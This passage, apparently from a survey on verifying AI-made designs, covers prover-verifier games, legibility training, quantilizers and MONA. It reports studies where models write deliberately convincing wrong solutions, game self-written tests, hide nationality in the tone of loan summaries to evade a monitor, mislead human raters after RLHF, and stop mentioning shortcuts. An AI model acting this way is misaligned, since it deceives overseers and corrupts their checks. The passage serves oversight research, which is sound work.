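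These figures cover only the weaknesses that the model reported, so they don't show how many it missed. One commenter on Wentworth's post raised this problem, noting that people can keep fixing the faults an AI reports, but eventually they want to know that none are left, and they cannot confirm that by checking individual reports.

Two readers can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain in a program. Suppose one AI finds 40 faults, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second AI found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 100. Together the two found 70, so about 30 remain. This works only if the readers miss faults independently. Two models with similar training probably overlook the same things, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Planting known faults avoids this problem, provided the planted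 faults resemble the real ones.

An explanation of how an artifact works needs even more care than a list of faults, because readers may accept it simply because it is clear, as the AI judges did in the trial with circuit faults. A useful explanation makes predictions that someone can test without trusting its author. For instance, Claude's repair of a radio chip design came with a predicted power loss that Zhou and Sengupta could check by simulation. Engineers, not the AI, should choose which claims to test, because the AI could leave out those most likely to fail.

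The reader should also have no reason to favor the design. An AI that explains its own work may repeat the mistake that caused a fault, and a deceptive one could hide the fault deliberately. Using a different model as the reader reduces both risks, but less so if the two models were trained on much the same data. Even an honest, independent reader becomes less reliable if a search keeps only the designs it approves, because the search is then optimizing for approval and may find designs that the reader misreads.

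### Which artifacts suit which substitute

| Artifact | Suitable substitute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Antennas and passive radio structures | Measuring a prototype | Conditions outside the tests |
| Mathematical proofs and small algorithms | Formal proof | A mistake in the statement |
| Libraries that read files or network data | Formal proof that they cannot crash | Wrong answers |
| Large applications that change every day | Tests and an independent AI reader | Faults that neither detects |
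| Proteins for use as drugs | Tests in cells, animals and people | Rare or delayed harm |

Tests work best when a copy behaves like the original and people can tolerate a failure. Proofs work best when the requirement is short and stays the same, which also makes the requirement worth many people's effort to check. An AI reader suits artifacts whose behaviour follows from a text or plan it can inspect. It would have been of limited use for Thompson's circuit, because the timing depended on something not shown in the wiring diagram.

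For some artifacts, none of these works well. Physicists cannot build several gravitational-wave detectors to see which works, and a proof about a detector would only be as good as the noise model it assumed. An AI could explain the detector's layout, but physicists would still have to decide whether the simulation used to design it had left anything out.

The plan in Yudkowsky's scenario is even harder to check. People could not rehearse it, nobody can write a specification of a good future for the world, and any AI able to explain the plan might have the same faults as the AI that wrote it. Christiano's argument is more convincing for the research that might come before such a plan, because people can divide research into smaller results, test each one and discard those that fail.

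## Training models to write solutions a weaker checker can follow

People use tests, proofs and AI readers to check an artifact after a model has produced it. Developers can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics, and much of the later work builds on their experiment.

### Training on correct answers alone

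In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, at first rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, which are the ones people most need to check.

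### How the game works

Kirchner and colleagues then adapted the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and other researchers had introduced in 2021. The prover is the large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, that judges them. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, some correct and some wrong.
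2. The verifier learns to give the correct solutions higher scores than the wrong ones.
3. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that score well with the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that score well.
4. The team adds the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in this round is less likely to work in the next.

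The verifier gives each solution a score V. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, by maximizing

ln σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

This value rises as the correct solution's score pulls ahead of the wrong one's.

The prover's reward depends on V′, which is V minus the average score of the solutions the prover has just written for the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or wrong and the prover is sneaky.

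| | Fits the role | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| V′ above zero | V′ | −V′ |
| V′ zero or below | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives V′ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are 1.5 and −0.5. The other two get −1 even if they are correct, because their scores are below average. A correct solution with a below-average score can therefore get a lower reward than a wrong one with a score slightly above average.

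The team chose this rule because a more natural one worked less well. Under the alternative, a solution earned V if it fitted the role and −2 otherwise. The prover quickly developed a different writing style for each role, and even a very small model could tell the styles apart. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the style instead of the mistakes. With the rule in the table, the two styles became almost indistinguishable by the last round.

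The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. In one late solution, the prover divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, and every later step follows correctly from that number.

### Accuracy given up for legibility

In theory, the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds, and the game ends when neither can do better. Kirchner and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the helpful prover is always correct, and the verifier accepts all its solutions and rejects every wrong one. But the theorem does not guarantee readable solutions, because a verifier that could work out every answer by itself would meet these conditions even if the solutions were gibberish.

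This may help explain why the verifier's size mattered. The training worked with verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. When the two were the same size, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it. A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made the training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything.

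The main test with people used 75 contractors, again with 45 seconds per solution. The team excluded four whose judgments were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did as well as they had with solutions from the original model, which had learned from derivations written by people. In an earlier pilot with ten contractors, accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

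According to OpenAI, the final prover's accuracy improved half as much as that of the prover trained only for correctness. The final prover reached about 60 percent and the other about 80 percent, so the price of comprehensibility is (80 − 60)/80, or 25 percent, for a reader who has 45 seconds to judge whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

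They also say they may have overestimated it, because their prover had to find the answer and justify it to the verifier in the same text. They suggest that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best, and another could turn its rough work into a clear solution.

### A separate translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a model, the solver, only to get correct answers, and then stopped changing it. Next they trained a translator, which receives a problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it.

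The translator also has two roles. As a faithful translator, it must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. As a sneaky one, it learns the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The argument that this game leads to checkable translations has three parts:

- Some verifier could classify every solution perfectly, so at an equilibrium the verifier makes no mistakes on the texts it receives. It therefore accepts every faithful translation with a correct answer.
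- If any wrong solution could earn a score above zero, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the verifier would then be making a mistake. So no wrong solution can earn such a score.
- A text that keeps the solver's answer always earns the faithful translator more than one that changes it, so the translator keeps the answer.

If the solver is wrong, the translator passes on the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. Real training may not reach this equilibrium, and until it does, the reward that Kim and Lee used gives the faithful translator some reason to make the solver's mistakes convincing. The translator writes four versions of each solution. It loses 2 points for a version that breaks its role or scores below average with the verifier. Otherwise, the reward depends on v′, the number of standard deviations by which the version's score exceeds the average. A faithful version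 earns v′ if the solver was right and loses v′ if the solver was wrong. With four versions, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7, so an above-average defense of a wrong answer always loses less than a below-average one.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, for the solver and translator, and a smaller one for the verifier. They tested the results on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
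|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation changed the score by about one problem in 1,024, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the method's advantage. In Kim and Lee's version of that game, accuracy was 61 percent lower than the solver's, compared with 25 percent lower in OpenAI's. They changed several training details and acknowledge that their prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

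Kim and Lee's results show that a translator can preserve accuracy. The translations also became shorter and better structured over eight rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people, so they have not yet shown that a translator makes solutions as easy for people to check as OpenAI's game did.

### Whether the translation matches the original

The translator is instructed to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether their final answers match. They matched on 99.8 percent of the test problems. This is a weak test, because the instructions include the solver's answer and the translator only has to copy it.

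In one of Kim and Lee's examples, the translators leave out the step a reader needs to check the answer. Readers borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and gets 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives the two daily figures and then the answer 168, without the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same figures and the answer 126. Both texts contain the same correct steps, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

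Other research confirms that a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, finds that 49.5 percent of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reach the correct answer. Some models relied on memorized facts, and others partly corrected themselves later. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models often adopted the suggestion and wrote a justification, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

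How much a mismatch matters depends on which version people use. If the translation is a complete argument, readers can rely on it no matter how the solver found the answer, just as mathematicians can use the readable edition of the Riemann proof without the original. Programmers run the C++ version of AlphaDev's sorting routines, so it no longer matters whether that version accurately describes the processor instructions. If people use the original artifact but read only the translation, they need separate evidence that the two agree. Software can check this for digital circuits, but there is no such test for a description of why a protein binds, so biologists would have to check its predictions in the laboratory.

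### Whether accurate models are harder to follow

Many current models write out long reasoning before answering, and developers train them largely on whether the final answer is correct. In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined about 90,000 of these reasoning traces from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and word puzzles.

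They measured how useful each trace was to a much weaker model. The weaker model received the first part of a trace and had to finish the problem, and then tried again with longer and longer parts. If f(k) is the share of problems it solved after seeing the first k of m parts, then

transfer utility = (f(1) + f(2) + ... + f(m)) / m

More accurate models tend to write less useful traces. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 82 percent of the problems correctly but came 11th out of 12 on transfer utility. The least accurate, a small NVIDIA model, answered 49 percent correctly and came first. DeepSeek-R1 was one exception, ranking second in accuracy and third in transfer utility. In a revised version of the study, which replaced the puzzles with law-school admission questions, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39.

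The method may explain part of the pattern, because the team used only traces that led to correct answers. The most accurate models' traces therefore covered more of the hard problems, which a weak model may fail even with a good explanation. Longer traces also tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.68, although a person in a hurry might prefer a short one. Google's two Gemma models were among the top three for brevity, lack of repetition and few changes of approach, but came seventh and ninth on transfer utility. The study had no human readers, so it does not show which measure matches what people find legible.

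The revised version also tests whether better traces help a weak model detect wrong solutions. In mathematics, the weak checker's warnings were more often justified when the solutions came from a model with higher transfer utility, even after the team controlled for length. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the team controlled for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the checker can redo a calculation but cannot work out a scientific fact it never learned.

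These comparisons do not show that training for correct answers caused the differences, since the models differ in many other ways. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained the same models in two ways, either rewarding only correct answers to school mathematics problems or having the models imitate worked solutions. When two of the three models were rewarded for correct answers, other models were less able to guess the answer from their reasoning. The third model, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that unusual language develops when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, which is also when people would most like to follow its reasoning. They tested only small models on one set of problems.

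They also prove that limiting how far a model may drift from human language limits the highest reward it can earn. This doesn't prove that the legibility tax is unavoidable, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model would count as having drifted even if it wrote perfectly clear English and differed from people only in being right more often. The theorem also leaves open how much a given limit lowers the maximum reward, and the reduction could be very small.

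Other training experiments suggest that the effect can be small. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to write reasoning other models can follow. Training for correctness alone lowered an AI judge's legibility ratings by 2.1 points on average, while training only for reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer raised them by 1.5. The method's gains in accuracy disappeared when it used a single model as the listener instead of several different ones.

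### Chips, large programs and proteins

School mathematics suits the prover-verifier game unusually well because a program can grade each answer instantly, solutions consist of short steps in words and numbers, and most readers could solve the problems themselves. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs problems with known answers and conclusions that people can justify in words. They give recognizing a face as an example that fails the second requirement, since most people do it easily but cannot explain how.

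Some programs meet the first condition because a formal verifier can grade them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training a model with rewards from such a verifier raised its success rate on DafnyBench, a set of verified-programming tasks, from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. This reward does not depend on whether people can follow the code.

Large applications rarely have a full specification, so developers would have to grade them with tests. A sneaky prover could then write programs with faults that the tests miss. The game would label these programs correct and train the verifier to accept them. The verifier could therefore be worse than useless for catching faults that tests miss, which are the ones that most need a reader.

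Chip and protein designs take too long to grade for this kind of training. A program could grade all of the roughly 256,000 solver solutions used in Kim and Lee's training, but commercial software can take days to evaluate a single floorplan, and a laboratory has to make and test each protein. Faster estimates exist for both, but a prover would learn to exploit their weaknesses, as the search that relied on AlphaFold2's confidence apparently did. A small verifier would also lack much of the knowledge needed to judge an explanation of a protein, so the result for science questions is probably a better guide here than the one for mathematics.

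A weak checker may be able to test parts of a claim without following the whole argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which a person can safely accept an AI's claim this way. Every check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the AI answers, and the person must be able to carry it out reliably.

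Matrix multiplication has a check of this kind. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a person picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. The chance that a wrong product passes five independent checks is at most 1 in 32. More checks are not always better, because each one gives the person another chance to make a mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 99 percent of the time would wrongly reject a true claim in about 5 percent of five-check reviews.

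Random checks help less when a fault is confined to one place. In a conference schedule with 100 requirements and one conflict, a randomly chosen check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the conflict. Checking all 100 requirements once is quicker than checking at random, which would take 299 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5 percent. A hidden fault in a large program is more like the schedule conflict than an error in the matrix product, except that nobody has a complete list of the program's requirements. Researchers can list some requirements for a designed protein, such as binding to the target and not to a particular similar protein. But no quick check of the written explanation has a known chance of revealing that the protein will fail.

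## Building a preference for understandable designs into search and training

Developers can also steer a search towards understandable designs without a prover-verifier game. They can penalize complexity, allow only readable forms, keep designs close to what people would produce, or reward ideas that people can foresee or learn.

### Charging for complexity

The simplest method subtracts a charge for size from the score:

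net score = score − w × size

Genetic programming, which evolves formulas or programs by altering and recombining them, often needs a charge like this because its candidates tend to grow longer without getting better. Programs that look for formulas to fit scientific data use similar charges. The weight w determines which candidate wins. Suppose a search has found four formulas, and w is the number of percentage points of accuracy it deducts per symbol:

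| Formula | Symbols | Accuracy | Net, w = 0.05 | Net, w = 0.5 | Net, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 80 | 79.9 | 78.5 | **71** |
| B | 7 | 90 | 89.7 | **86.5** | 69 |
| C | 20 | 94 | **93** | 84 | 34 |
| D | 60 | **95** | 92 | 65 | −85 |

Without a complexity penalty, D wins. A penalty weight of 0.05 makes C the winner, which loses about 1 percent of D's accuracy. Choosing B loses about 5 percent, and choosing A loses about 16 percent. A tiny weight matters only when candidates tie, as the packing plans did. A weight above 15 would favor a single-constant formula that is right half the time, for the same reason that models rewarded only for code quality wrote empty programs.

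A fixed weight can also miss the formula a reader needs. A fifth formula with 12 symbols and an accuracy of 91 would outscore B only if w is below 0.2, and C only if w is above 0.375, so it would never have the top score. Someone who can follow 12 symbols but not 20 would get B, which is one point less accurate than the fifth formula. A search can avoid this by keeping the most accurate formula of each size and letting the reader choose.

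Penalizing a design's size may not worsen its performance if the penalty also makes the search easier, as the penalty on connections seems to have done in the retina experiment. But size is only a rough guide to how hard something is to understand. The compact edition of the Riemann proof, for instance, may well be harder to follow than the longer one.

### Allowing only readable forms

Developers can instead have the search write designs in a small language where every design takes a form people know. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) did this for job shops, where each job needs a series of operations on particular machines and each machine handles one operation at a time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

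Factories often use simple rules to decide what to do next, such as taking the shortest operation or the job with the most work left. Programs in the team's language can only choose between five such rules, using if-else conditions. Each condition adds up five weighted measures and a constant, and checks whether the total is above zero. The measures include the share of machines that are free (F), the share of operations that are ready to start (R), and three measures of how evenly work is spread: across machines (M), across jobs by remaining time (J), and by shortest remaining operation (S). One program from the search works like this:

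1. If 1.00 + 0.79M − 0.84F + 1.20R − 0.84J − 1.84S is above zero, take the job with the most work remaining.
2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24M + 1.66F + 1.35R − 1.98J + 1.46S is above zero, take the job with the fewest operations remaining.
3. Otherwise, take the shortest operation.

The search randomly changes the structure of the best program so far, for instance by swapping one rule for another or rebuilding everything below a condition. For each new structure, it tunes the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. The best program goes on to the next round.

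Hu and colleagues compared the programs with a neural network that chose among the same five rules and with neural networks that build or improve whole schedules. The table shows the percentage by which each schedule was longer than the best known one, for some of the problem sizes in one standard collection.

| Jobs × machines | Best simple rule | Network choosing rules | Readable program | Best whole-schedule network | Conventional solver, one hour |
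|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| 20 × 20 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The readable programs beat the rule-choosing network in all 16 groups of problems across two collections. The best whole-schedule network beat the readable programs in 13 groups, but the readable programs' schedules were at most about 3 percent longer. On the smallest problems in the table, their schedules were about 9 percent longer than the conventional solver's. On the largest, they found shorter schedules than the solver did in an hour.

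These results do not show that readable programs are inherently better than networks at choosing rules. The network received the schedule's length only at the end of each trial, so it was hard to tell which of its many choices had helped. The program search avoids this difficulty because it needs only one total per program. Hu and colleagues also searched for a separate program for each problem, which took about 22 minutes on average for this collection. A factory manager would want to know whether a program found for this week's orders also works on next week's.

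It is also unclear how readable the programs are. An engineer can see that the example program shifts from favoring the job with the most work towards favoring the one with the fewest operations when more machines are free. It is harder to say why one weight is 1.84 and not 1.2. The team limited programs to a depth of 4 because people find large ones hard to understand. If that means four levels of conditions, a program could still have 15 conditions and 90 weights. ChatGPT-4.1 explained the example program, but the paper describes no test with factory schedulers.

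Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the restricted programs can perform than the best possible way of choosing between the five rules. Each extra level of conditions multiplies this limit by a constant c below 1. If c is 0.8, four levels reduce the limit to 41 percent of its starting value and eight levels to 17 percent. The proof assumes that every condition substantially narrows the range of situations in all respects at once. A condition that separates situations only by the number of free machines would not do this, so real programs may need many more levels.

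### Staying close to human designs

A small language excludes anything its authors did not provide for. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a looser restriction, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the problem with an AI that has to make money on the stock market and maximizes its winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works in three steps:

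1. It starts from a baseline, such as the range of designs that human engineers would produce, with each design as likely as it would be from them.
2. It ranks these designs by score and keeps the best fraction q.
3. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely each is in the baseline.

The random choice limits the harm from designs that score well but have hidden faults. If a design has probability p in the baseline, its probability after selection is at most p/q, because the designs that remain share a total baseline probability of q. Expected harm is the sum of each design's probability multiplied by its harm. No probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so if harm is never negative,

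expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline

With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times the baseline. Suppose one human design in 100,000 has a fault that causes $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 per design. In the worst case, the fault raises the score enough to put every faulty design in the top 1 percent. One in 1,000 designs in that group is then faulty, and the expected damage is $1,000 per design. A search that always takes the top-scoring design could pick a faulty one every time, causing $1 million of damage each time.

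The method gives up some performance. If the scores of human designs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the top 1 percent average about 127. The best of a million such designs would score about 149, so the loss is about 15 percent. The loss could be much larger compared with designs that no engineer would think of. A design that appears once in a billion human attempts has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of selection, so the method would almost never select something like Thompson's circuit.

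The same reasoning applies to comprehensibility. If one human design in 1,000 is incomprehensible to colleagues, then at most 10 percent of the quantilizer's choices with q = 0.01 will be incomprehensible to them. If the rate is one in 20, the calculated limit is 500 percent, so every design in the top 1 percent could be incomprehensible.

Taking the best of n independent drafts has a similar limit. The chosen draft can have a given fault only if at least one of the n drafts has it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single draft does. Kadam's best-of-four method for code therefore cannot make any kind of fault more than four times as common as in the model's ordinary output. But this limit is relative to that output, which may already differ from what people would write in ways nobody has noticed.

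### Rewarding steps that people can foresee

Systems like AlphaChip build a design in many steps and learn only from the final result. They may therefore learn to take early steps that improve that result for reasons nobody understands. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing the reward for such steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the total of all future rewards. MONA trains each step only on

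immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must not wait to see what happens. In floorplanning, for example, an engineer could approve of placing two memories side by side because they exchange data. A strange position that happened to shorten the wires 50 steps later would earn nothing extra.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid tests and for passing them, but not for testing the problem thoroughly. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA and the same reward scheme, it earned less total reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests. Writing easy tests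 no longer increased its reward, because the test-writing step received no credit for the program's success.

In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications and then used only its summaries to accept or reject them. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone instead, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with concern. Each summary looked reasonable, and a reader would have had to compare many to notice the code. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

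MONA does not train the model to take good steps that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer could not have foreseen its value, so MONA would probably not have produced it. The team thinks giving up such moves is unnecessary for current systems but may be worthwhile for much more capable ones.

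The method does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It can also still reward the model for making a step look more promising than it is. The original problem can return if approval depends on actual outcomes. When the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model complete the loan decision, the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality.

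MONA makes the steps foreseeable, but that doesn't guarantee the finished design will be understandable. An overseer might understand the reason for each of 300 placements and still be unable to predict what will happen if one memory gets bigger.

### Keeping ideas that people can learn

People eventually understood move 37, so requiring their approval in advance may exclude ideas they could learn. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes the method in detail.

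The team compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. For each comparison, they looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that separated the two, and treated it as a candidate concept. They then tried to teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. This student trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and was tested on others. To count as teachable, a concept had to help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did.

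The teachability stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. A novelty test then removed 27.1 percent of the rest, because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both stages.

Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

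| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Going by the percentages, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. One concept was to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, even if this broke familiar principles. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before and two of four after. Another concept prioritized space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before studying but rejected the right move in a later one.

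This experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned partly to guess what AlphaZero would do. The new puzzles may also have been easier. The test of the student network included a comparison with random positions, but the test of the grandmasters had no comparison. A second group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero games would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

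AlphaZero's play did not get worse, because the team only selected ideas from a finished system. But the filter may have discarded valuable ideas that are hard to teach. Developers could go further and reward a search for finding designs from which a student learns quickly. The student's progress would then be part of the score, so the search could raise its score by exploiting any weakness in the student or the test.

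### How a search can game these measures

Penalizing a design's size encourages dense notation, and restricting the language it is written in can leave its complexity in the numbers. Measures based on people's judgments also have weaknesses. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to produce output that a second model predicts people will rate highly. Wen and colleagues applied it to questions about long texts and to programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a text and ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments. RLHF raised their approval rate by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for the text questions and 14.3 points for the programs, but barely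 improved the correctness of the output.

| | Wrong judgments before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Text questions, reward from ratings for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

For programs, the evaluators ended up judging not much better than chance. The model had learned to avoid the common errors that people look for, and its code had become less readable. It also wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators tried. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). But like the evaluators' own checks, it missed faults that simple tests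 don't reveal, and the model learned to exploit this. A comprehensibility score based on how confident readers feel would be open to the same problem.

Discouraging visible signs of a fault can also backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run in which the reward also depended on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning reward without doing the task properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

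The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. Something similar could happen to the text inside an artifact. If a readability reward penalized comments such as "this fails for negative numbers", a model could raise its score by deleting the comment without fixing the fault, and readers would lose the warning.

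### What a sound measure needs

These failures suggest testing what readers can do with a design instead of asking whether they find it clear. For the scheduling program, testers could give factory planners ten minutes to study it, then ask which job it will choose in situations they have not seen. If the program chooses the job with the most work 90 percent of the time, a planner who always gives that answer will be right 90 percent of the time without understanding the program. The test should therefore concentrate on situations where the program chooses a different job, so that guessing does not earn a good score.

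Testers also need to plant faults, for example by changing the sign of one weight, and mix the faulty versions with sound ones. They can then score readers by

share of faulty versions flagged − share of sound versions flagged

A reader who finds 80 percent of the faulty versions and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones scores 0.7. A reader who approves everything or flags everything scores 0. This measure would not reward the kind of persuasion that Wen and colleagues found, because approving more faulty versions lowers the score. The testers should include some faults that appear only on rare inputs, and should choose the faults after the search has finished so that the search cannot tailor designs to them.

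Testing how well people can find faults in a design takes a lot of their time. Suppose readers find 70 percent of the faults in one design and 80 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, testers would need about 290 judgments per design. At ten minutes each, the judgments for both designs would take nearly 100 hours. A search that tries thousands of candidates would have to use an AI reader for most of them.

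Developers would then have to check the AI reader against people regularly. Matching people's opinions would not be enough, since Wen's reward did that well, so they would also have to check the AI reader against the truth. They should keep some human tests out of training. If the AI reader's scores rise but people's results on those tests do not, the search is probably exploiting flaws in the AI reader.

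If developers train a model on the measure for many rounds, the model can learn to produce misleading designs that it would almost never have produced before. Using the measure only to choose the best of four finished drafts limits this risk. If one draft in 1,000 is misleadingly clear, developers will pick such a draft at most 4 times in 1,000, even if the measure always prefers it.
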